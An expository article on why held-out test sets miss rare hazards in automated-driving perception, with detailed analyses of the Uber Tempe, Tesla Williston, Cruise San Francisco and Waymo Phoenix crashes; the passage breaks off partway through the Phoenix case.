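# Rare hazards and the limits of test sets in automated driving

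## Corner cases and why held-out test sets miss them

An automated vehicle uses sensors and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. Its perception software identifies what surrounds the vehicle, such as cars, pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights and objects lying in the lane. Engineers build this software mainly by machine learning, fitting a model to a large body of labelled recordings, and judge the result partly by its score on recordings they kept back. The score is a good guide to the situations that fill most driving hours, but a poor guide to hazards so uncommon that the recordings contain few or no examples. People in the field call these hazards corner cases or edge cases, terms with nearly the same meaning.

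### From sensor readings to objects

Many automated vehicles combine cameras, lidar and radar. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reviews what each contributes. Cameras give detailed colour images, so they are best for recognising objects and reading signs, but they perform worse in darkness and glare. Lidar measures distance with laser beams and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. It works at night but performs worse in heavy rain or fog. Radar measures speed well, has a long range and works in bad weather, but its resolution is too coarse to show much about what an object is.

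Software then has to merge these readings, a step called fusion. Fusion can happen early, for instance when the software projects radar points onto the camera image before any model has processed either. It can also happen late, when a separate detector for each sensor produces its own list of objects and a final step reconciles the lists. The most widely used arrangement is in between. A network turns each sensor's data into features (learned numerical summaries), a second stage combines the features, and a third converts the combination into objects. An object here is a record with a class such as "pedestrian", a position and a size, and often a speed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder of this sort, which fuses data from all three sensors over time and passes objects and features to the components that predict what other road users will do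 and plan a path.

How a system combines camera and lidar data particularly affects its detection of rare objects. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, judged lidar data too sparse for even a human to recognise some small objects, such as strollers. They improved detection of rare objects by keeping a lidar detection only where a camera-based detector had found something nearby. That rule removes many false alarms, but it would also discard a real stroller that the camera-based detector had missed.

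### What a held-out score estimates

Developers divide their labelled recordings into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set that they hold back until the end. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the method as a rule that developers may do anything with the training set, and models compete on the test set. Holding data back matters because a model can score well on examples it has effectively memorised.

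If the test examples are independent draws from some distribution, and nobody has tuned the model on them, the average error on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the average error over that distribution. But the developer sampled particular streets, seasons and hours, which may differ from those the vehicle will meet. The average can also hide failures on rare kinds of road user. Suppose each kind makes up a share *p* of all encounters and the model misses a fraction *r* of them. The overall miss rate is then the sum of *p* × *r* over all kinds. A kind that makes up one encounter in 10,000 adds only 0.01 percentage points, even if the model misses it every time. A detector that misses 0.5% of everything else would have an overall miss rate of about 0.51%, and no one would notice the failure from that total.

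Reporting results class by class helps, provided that the classes include the rare ones. The usual measure, mean average precision (mAP), scores each class from 0 to 100 on both missed objects and false alarms, then averages the scores with equal weight. But in nuScenes, a widely used public driving dataset, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest, by Peri and colleagues' count, and the standard benchmark either ignores rare classes or merges them into larger ones. It counts children, construction workers and police officers as "pedestrian", a class made up mostly of adults. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) scored a recent detector separately on common and rare classes, and it reached 79.8 mAP on the common ones and 9.2 on the rare ones. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) found a similar pattern, with nearly half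 of the classes analysed scoring under 10%. These are research detectors trained on public data, and a company with a large fleet may do much better, but an average over classes can still hide poor results on rare ones.

Finer classes do not remove the problem, because members of one class can differ greatly. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) deals with cases such as irregularly shaped vehicles. These share the label "vehicle" with thousands of ordinary cars, so counting labels does not reveal that they are rare.

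The choice of test data can change which model scores best. In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) collected dangerous scenes in a driving simulator. One person steered while seeing only a network's interpretation of the scene, and a second person, who saw the ordinary image, intervened when the first drove dangerously. They then compared networks trained on the same amount of data. On ordinary test scenes, a network whose training data had extra pedestrians scored 0.559 for pedestrians (on a scale where 1 means that predicted and true pixels match exactly), while one whose training data included the dangerous scenes scored 0.538. On dangerous test scenes, the first scored 0.540 and the second 0.568. Each test set had only 21 scenes, so the gaps are weak evidence about which network is better in general, but they illustrate that a score depends on the test scenes as well as the model.

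### Defining corner cases and the long tail

Researchers have no agreed definition of a corner case. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) requires a relevant object in a relevant location that the driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that appears suddenly in the sky doesn't qualify, because it is irrelevant to the driving. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) drops the relevance requirement and defines a corner case as an input, with its label, whose probability under the training data is close to zero.

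*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by the safety engineer Phil Koopman, defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented there, however common it may be on the road. High-visibility vests would be an edge case if the developer had collected data only away from construction zones. This definition helps counter the excuse that an incident was "just" a rare event. But Koopman also holds that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect shows by definition that the vehicle met an edge case. Used that broadly, the term can no longer help an investigator distinguish a gap in the data from, for example, a badly designed rule for combining detections. A narrower definition is better suited to discussing test coverage, in which a corner case is a hazardous or difficult input so rare that ordinary data collection captures few or no examples.

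Driving has a long tail (also called a heavy tail) of corner cases, which are individually rare but so numerous that together they occur often enough to matter. Koopman compares the problem to learning a lottery's payoffs by buying a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly lack a grand prize, whose odds are about 1 in 292 million, even though that is the outcome people care about most. Driving is harder in one respect, because nobody has a list of the possible outcomes and their odds. Estimating the total probability of the unseen outcomes takes a separate calculation.

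Dataset builders need a working rule, and their rules differ:

- Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving logs with automatic criteria, which selected 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the total. One of their categories is debris, such as furniture or animals in the road.
- *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) uses nuScenes as a reference and treats whatever falls outside the most frequent 80% as long-tail. Night driving qualifies, because 88% of the reference scenes are in daylight.
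- *nuReasoning* (2026) counts a clip only if the unusual element clearly changes the vehicle's behaviour, for example by making it brake or wait.

Night driving is not rare on real roads, so "tested on long-tail data" means little unless the developer states the rule for what counts as long-tail. Xu and colleagues' search criteria rely on labels that detection and tracking software produced automatically, so a hazard the software missed was less likely to enter the dataset.

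### Five levels of corner case

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases by how hard they should be, in theory, to detect, and this is the most common way of sorting them.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the sensor image is faulty | Low sun at the end of a tunnel overexposes the camera image (a sensor artifact) |
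| Domain | The whole setting differs from the training data | A car trained in continental Europe drives on the left in Britain |
| Object | A kind of thing the model does not know | A person with a rollator, a wheeled walking frame, crosses at a traffic light |
| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | A tree lies across a city street after a storm (debris) |
| Scenario | A sequence of events over time | A person steps into the road from behind a parked construction trailer |

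Their examples concern cameras. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces a later scheme that adds lidar and radar, with entries such as black cars that disappear from a lidar point cloud and interference between radars. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, still describes corner cases by level.

The levels work well for thinking up tests but less well for measuring coverage. Schmidt and colleagues object that the levels are based on scenes that humans find difficult and ignore what a given model was trained on. For instance, Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level anomaly, but some commercial driving systems operate only in traffic jams. Even the fallen tree is a corner case only for some models, since a detector that ignores location would treat it like any other tree. A test set with examples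 at all five levels may still include only a tiny share of the hazards at each.

### Unfamiliar, rare and newly combined inputs

People often use "edge case" for three situations that call for different remedies. Koopman explains one of them, the unfamiliar input, with a simplified picture in which each point is one piece of training data and the points form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. He then adds two new points. Point A, between the clusters, might be a damp road after the rain has stopped, which the model could arbitrarily treat as fully dry or fully wet. Point B, far from both clusters, might be a frozen or flooded road, and the model has no basis for responding to it.

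Points A and B are inputs unlike the training data. The developer can usually identify the condition missing from that data, and can then collect data in that condition or keep the vehicle out of it.

A legitimate but rare input is harder to plan for. Spilled oil or sand can make a road slippery on a dry day, and a developer who rightly collects data on dry days can still have too small a sample to include a spill. A test set drawn at random from the same recordings will probably lack one for the same reason.

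New combinations of ordinary things cause a different kind of problem, because a checklist of objects will not reveal them. In Koopman's example, a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which a good training set contains, can call for different behaviour. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Just twenty yes-or-no features of a scene allow more than a million combinations. In the survey behind *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 58.9% of responses mentioned too little diversity in corner cases, and one respondent wanted a black animal crossing in front of a fast vehicle in heavy fog at night.

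### Absent from training, from testing, or from both

A corner case can be missing from the training data, the test data, or both, and the developer learns something different in each case.

| | Present in test data | Absent from test data |
|---|---|---|
| **Present in training data** | How often the model handles the case, though only roughly if examples are few | Nothing measured; the model may or may not have learned the case |
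| **Absent from training data** | How the model copes with something it has not trained on | Nothing; the score is the same whether the vehicle would brake or not |

Chance often decides whether a rare hazard ends up in the training set, the test set or both. If a developer has recorded three encounters with a hazard and randomly assigns a fifth of all encounters to the test set, the probability that none of the three lands there is 0.8³, or about 51%. Developers can avoid this by choosing the split deliberately. Xu and colleagues, for example, included some cities only in their test set to measure how well models generalise to unfamiliar places.

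Once a developer adds a missed test example to the training data, a later success on it no longer shows how the model handles new inputs, so the test set loses some of its value. Training on a case also does not guarantee that the model will handle it. Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's vehicles to stop for school buses.

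### The terms of a coverage claim, and an example

Developers limit the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to operate. They do not need to test in snow if they exclude it from the ODD, but they cannot exclude wheelchair users from a city street.

Within the ODD, the sensible unit to count is the encounter, meaning one meeting between the vehicle and one hazard or road user, however many camera frames record it. A camera that takes ten images a second will photograph the same pedestrian sixty times in six seconds. Counting those images as sixty successes would overstate the evidence, because they all record one encounter.

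Test results then feed into an assurance argument, or safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It usually includes a coverage claim, meaning a claim that testing has addressed a stated share or list of the situations the system will meet. Such claims can carry legal weight. In Germany, as Bogdoll and colleagues describe, developers of vehicles that drive without human backup inside their ODD must demonstrate safety against a catalogue of test scenarios, and rare cases are hard to cover in such a catalogue.

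In an invented example, a developer tests a pedestrian detector on 30,000 held-out pedestrian encounters from its ODD, a set of city streets, and the detector misses none. Reviewers then sort the pedestrians in the recordings by hand. None was in a wheelchair, and three were pushing bicycles, as was the woman whom an Uber test vehicle struck and killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

The developer wants to write that its testing covers pedestrians. If the detector had missed all three people with bicycles, its score would have fallen only from 100% to 99.99%. Detecting all three puts only a loose upper bound on how often it misses such people. The test set includes no wheelchair users, so the score would be 100% whether the detector recognises all of them or none. If the training data contains hundreds of wheelchair users, the detector may well have learned to recognise them, but the 30,000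 test encounters cannot confirm it.

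## What happened in the 2018 Tempe crash

In the Tempe crash, the vehicle's software never labelled the woman with the bicycle a pedestrian. The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but several design rules then kept the vehicle from braking, and perception scores do not measure such rules. The evidence therefore only partly supports the common later account of the crash as a case of a rare input that testing had missed.

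The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking her bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an automated driving system still in development, which used one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes on a route Uber had mapped in advance. One Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

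### From first detection to impact

Investigators built this timeline from the vehicle's data. The label "other" means the software had detected an object but could not classify it.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar first detects her, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | Lidar detects her; the software treats her as a new object |
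| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | New label, so no tracking history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | The label holds, so the software can use her recent positions |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static or along the left lane | Each change of label discards the history again |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | New label, no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | The label holds |
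| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the Volvo's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

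The vehicle had begun to slow slightly before the emergency, but only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Every label in the timeline came from radar or lidar. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, so the darkness may have made her harder to classify, though it did not prevent detection.

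### Why the software did not predict that she would cross

The software detected and tracked each object, labeled it, and then predicted its path. The prediction was based on the object's recent positions (its tracking history) and a "goal" that the software assigned according to the label. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane.

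When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as a new object. A single position is not enough to determine speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that a relabelled object would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software relabelled her repeatedly and each time discarded the evidence of her movement. The NTSB describes this rule but does not give Uber's reason for it.

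Even with a stable label, the software might not have predicted the pedestrian's path correctly if the label was wrong. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a few tenths of a second, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the Volvo. A longer tracking history might have corrected this, but the software never kept one label long enough to show whether it would have.

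The software did not assign a goal to objects labelled "other", since it had no basis for guessing where they were heading. It treated their current location as fixed and did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the vehicle's path, so an unknown object approaching from the side became relevant only when it reached the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the Volvo's lane, and the software planned to pass to the right of what it predicted would be a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved too far across for that plan to work.

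The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. Herzberg was not near a crosswalk, and the software did not continuously classify her as a pedestrian.

The NTSB's final report is inconsistent about why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its factual section says this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. Its analysis section treats the problem as a classification error, and says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report, made the stronger claim that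 the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk.

Extra training images might have helped if the classifier simply made a mistake, but not if a rule ruled out the pedestrian label away from crosswalks. A classifier mistake fits the rest of the design better, because the software had a procedure for predicting the movement of pedestrians outside crosswalks, which would be pointless if it could never label them.

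### Why the vehicle did not brake hard

The software treated a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision would require harsher braking than its normal limits allowed. The limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) and a rate of change of deceleration, known as jerk, of 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

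Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the vehicle brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, contrary to the IEEE Spectrum account. The alarm sounded only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, which left an operator who was not already looking at the road almost no time to respond.

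After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound the alarm and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe, because Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have helped much, because the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and limited jerk to 5 m/s³. At that limit, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s². A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the Volvo would still have been travelling at more than 30 mph when it hit her.

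### The disabled Volvo functions and the distracted operator

The Volvo had factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These functions switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between competing commands.

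Volvo later simulated how its warning and braking functions would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before. Without any action by the driver, the vehicle avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, the vehicle slowed enough for her to walk clear.

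The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at constant speed. It therefore tested whether Volvo's functions could stop the car in time, not whether they would have recognised a person with a bicycle at night. The car was also travelling close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function worked. Physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provide some independent support. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

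The operator was the remaining safeguard. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and that she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

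Uber's arrangements made such a lapse more likely. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each test vehicle, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and people tend to stop paying attention to automation that seldom fails, which is known as automation complacency.

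The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings concern safety, not legal liability. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

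### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had changed several of the rules described above and restored Volvo's safety functions:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes.
- It can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
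- It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes hard even when that can only reduce the force of an impact.
- The jerk limit is 20 m/s³, which allows braking to build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stay on while Uber's system is driving.

Uber also returned to two people per vehicle, installed cameras that alert an inattentive driver and notify a supervisor, and created a separate safety department.

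Uber then ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her path correctly, and began braking more than four seconds before that time.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. Uber's engineers knew about this encounter when they changed the software, so the encounter was no longer a fresh test. It is also unclear which change made the difference, because the new version included others. The software now recognised her as a pedestrian, so the run did not test how well it would cope if its classification of her kept changing.

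### Was the crash a rare input missing from test data?

The NTSB's timeline later ruled out an early explanation, that the system had failed to detect her in the dark. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), written within weeks of the crash, described Uber's systems as unable to detect her and tried various object recognisers on the dashboard video. The darkness in that video was also misleading. When Tempe police returned at the same time of night, an officer driving the Volvo could see a colleague in similar clothes, with a bicycle, from 637 feet away.

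According to a newer explanation, the system detected the pedestrian but could not have expected her. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an account in which nobody had programmed the system to classify a jaywalker and "the AI had unexpected inputs". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites Tempe and other crashes to argue for detecting unfamiliar inputs and testing on rare events. Both measures may be worthwhile, but people crossing in the middle of a block are hardly rare.

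Uber's operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers while testing, "routinely" according to one part of the NTSB's report and "occasionally" according to another. By the time of the crash, Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber had identified the hazard and used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but its software still could not assign a jaywalker the goal of crossing the road. The encounter was within the ODD, since Uber allowed testing at night and at speeds up to 45 mph. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a separate statement that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75% in darkness.

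People pushing bicycles across a road at night may be uncommon in a dataset, and a person with a bicycle may be hard to classify from lidar. The NTSB does not describe Uber's training or test data, so its report does not show whether either lacked such examples. A gap in the data could explain the wrong labels, but not why the software discarded her tracking history whenever the label changed.

### What a better test set would have exposed

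A test set with enough people pushing bicycles could have revealed that the software often mislabelled them. If the classifier had consistently labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from the start, the software, as designed, could have used her movement to predict that she would cross, and the vehicle might have stopped.

Whether a test would also have revealed that the software kept changing its label for Herzberg would have depended on how Uber designed and scored it. If Uber had scored only whether the software detected something at her position, the software would have succeeded almost every time. A test on separate images would have counted the wrong labels but missed the changes between them, because it would not have compared one image with the next.

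*Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) makes this point about object detectors in general. Ordinary labels record what is in each image, but they are not enough to tell whether a detector found the same object in two similar images. Test builders therefore need to give each object one ID throughout the video so that they can compare results for it over time.

With such identities, testers can easily calculate a flip rate, which *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition, defines as the share of consecutive observations in which the label of the same physical sign changes. In the Tempe timeline, Herzberg's label changed at least five times in 4.4 seconds, not counting the "several" alternations between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds. A flip rate would have clearly flagged this encounter. But a system that always gives the same wrong label has a flip rate of zero, so testers need to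 report the flip rate alongside accuracy.

A detector's stability depends on more than its labels. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) argues that standard detection and tracking scores do not measure whether a detector's output is steady over time. It proposes an index that combines the stability of an object's confidence score, position, size and heading. Errors in position or heading can also cause wrong path predictions, even when the label is correct.

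A better test set for the Tempe problem would have consisted of whole encounters, including people with bicycles crossing at night away from crosswalks, with results for label accuracy and flip rate. Uber may already have had suitable recordings, since its cars had often driven the route and encountered jaywalkers.

### What only a system-level test or hazard analysis would have exposed

A perception test only compares labels with the correct answers, so even a perfect measurement of the flip rate would not have revealed what the rest of the software did after each flip. A flip might do little harm if the software kept an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's design, a flip erased that history, and with it the evidence that a person was walking into the road.

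Engineers could have found the problem by testing the connection between the two stages. They could have taken a recording of any ordinary pedestrian crossing a road, changed the label every half second, and checked whether the predicted path still crossed the road. Uber's software would have repeatedly predicted a stationary object.

The treatment of "other" objects needs a similar test, in which an unidentified object moves steadily towards the vehicle's lane. Uber's software would have ignored the object until it reached the lane. Training on more kinds of object would make this less common, but some objects will always be unfamiliar, and the software would still ignore those until they reached the lane.

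Perception tests are even less able to detect suppressed braking, because they do not run the braking rules. Engineers could have found this problem through a hazard analysis, a structured review of how each part of a design could contribute to harm, by asking what happens if the software recognises a real emergency late while the operator is looking away. Uber's rules already specified that the car would go a second without braking or alerting the operator, then sound an alarm and slow gently. The engineers could also have asked what still protected a pedestrian once Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and removed the second person from the vehicle.

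A full test on a closed course would have checked all of these parts together. Thatcham's recreation needed a dummy, a bicycle and a track, and Uber already used dummies in operator training. A similar test of Uber's complete system, with a dummy crossing away from a crosswalk, could have revealed a failure to brake even if nobody knew which rule caused it. That failure would have given engineers a reason to examine the software before the crash, though one successful run would not have proved the system safe, since its labels for an object can change from one run to the next.

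## Deciding whether a crash reveals a gap in test data

In the Tempe crash, more test examples could have exposed the system's wrong labels for the pedestrian, but not the rule that discarded her tracking history. Reviewers can separate the faults in other crashes by tracing how the system handled the hazard at each step, from detection to braking.

### Six questions for a reviewer

1. Was the hazard inside the ODD? The reviewer should compare the ODD that the developer declared with the conditions in which the software would actually run. If the hazard was outside the declared ODD, the developer had less reason to test for it, but needed some way to keep the vehicle out.
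2. Did any sensor register it? Raw recordings answer this. If no sensor picked up the hazard, more labelled data will not help, and the vehicle may need different sensors.
3. Did the software detect it and label it correctly? Perception scores measure this stage.
4. Did the software predict its motion correctly? The reviewer can compare the predicted path with the one the object took.
5. Did the planner, the component that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, respond correctly and in time? This includes what it did after any collision.
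6. Would adding examples to the test set have exposed the fault? The reviewer should name the examples and the score that would have changed. An engineer must have been able to think of them beforehand, since anyone can design a test for a crash that has already happened.

Answering all six questions is useful even after finding a fault, because a later stage may also have failed. A crash reveals a gap in test data if the hazard was inside the ODD, the test set had few or no examples of it, and a test with such examples would have exposed the fault. Outsiders usually have to infer what the test set contained. Even when a hazard is rare, its rarity may not explain the crash.

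### Williston: a limit that engineers already knew about

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S drove under its trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, which steered and controlled speed but relied on the driver to watch the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that the car was travelling at 74 mph in clear daylight, and that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond. Neither Autopilot nor the car's automatic emergency braking reacted.

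Whether the truck was inside the ODD depends on whether the reviewer takes the ODD from the manual or from the software. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering function as intended only for "highways and limited-access roads", and limited-access roads have no crossing traffic. This road had ordinary intersections, though one NTSB board member pointed out that it was arguably a highway. The software did not enforce the manual's restriction. It classed the road as "preferred" and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph.

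The record does not establish what the sensors registered. Investigators recovered images from the car's memory card, but none from the crash. The car's data contain no sign that the software identified the truck.

A likely reason appears in *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's software classified vehicles using a large dataset of images of their rear ends, so it would not have treated the side of a trailer as a target. The radar targeted vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

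The dataset therefore had a gap, but engineers already knew its consequences. Researchers working for NHTSA had tested automatic braking on crossing vehicles and reported in 2011 that no system could respond reliably, partly because the target was in view so briefly. After the crash, NHTSA repeated such tests with a Tesla and a Mercedes, and neither responded effectively. None of the manufacturers and suppliers it contacted had designed their braking systems for crossing traffic.

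More images of trailers would only have confirmed this limit. Crossing traffic was not rare either, since intersection crashes made up 36% of all crashes, according to a figure the NTSB cites. Engineers could have found the danger earlier by comparing the known limit with the roads where drivers could turn on Autopilot. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA found no defect because the system had performed as designed, but that does not mean the design was safe on that road.

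The hazard recurred on 1 March 2019, when another Tesla using Autopilot hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 2020).

### San Francisco: a rare collision, then an unsafe manoeuvre

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

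Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, does not cover technical safety. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash, but the public version of its report is partly redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline.

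The robotaxi was on an ordinary city street, and its operational design domain (ODD) included pedestrians. Its software began tracking the woman 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Tracking became unreliable after the Nissan struck her. The software stopped tracking her 2.0 seconds before the robotaxi's impact and classified her only intermittently after that.

Prediction failed earlier. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for possible collisions between other road users.

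The robotaxi also responded late. She entered its lane about 21.5 feet ahead, 0.78 seconds before impact. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the robotaxi took about half a second to send its braking command and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The robotaxi then stopped for about a twentieth of a second before moving again. It had misread the collision as a side impact and was trying to pull over to a stable stop, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the robotaxi had inaccurate information about where the woman was, which part of the vehicle had hit her, and where the vehicle itself was. The robotaxi stopped early because a wheel slipped against her legs. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera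 throughout.

Fox Business reports that Exponent concluded the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman argues that there were several warnings, including a pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane and a neighbouring Nissan that hit her and then braked hard. He also notes that Exponent listed the failure to anticipate that she might enter the robotaxi's lane as a contributing factor. These positions are partly compatible, because a robotaxi probably can't be expected to predict exactly where a person will land, but it can be expected to slow down near someone stranded in traffic. The direction in which she was moving when the Nissan hit her is redacted, so outsiders can't fully judge how predictable her path was.

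The rare part was the Nissan throwing a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane. Test recordings of people falling, lying down or partly hidden close to the vehicle could have exposed the weak tracking, but they would not have tested the decision to drive on. A closed-course test with a dummy under the vehicle could have tested that decision, as could a hazard analysis of what the software must know before it moves after a collision. In Koopman's view, the vehicle should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before driving on.

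### Phoenix: a pickup towed at an angle

The evidence on the next three cases comes mainly from recall reports that manufacturers filed with NHTSA. A recall can simply announce a software change, and Waymo (2024) explained that it used its first notice to tell the public about an update it had already begun to install. All three reports list the cause of the defect as "not reported".

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared turn lane, towing a pickup backwards. The pickup was angled partly into the next lane, where a Waymo vehicle approached from behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

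The software evidently detected the pickup, because the reported defect was an incorrect prediction of how the pickup would move. KRTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck* quotes the company's explanation, a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. The software may have expected the pickup to travel in the direction it pointed, or to follow directly behind the tow truck, but the report does not explain the error further.

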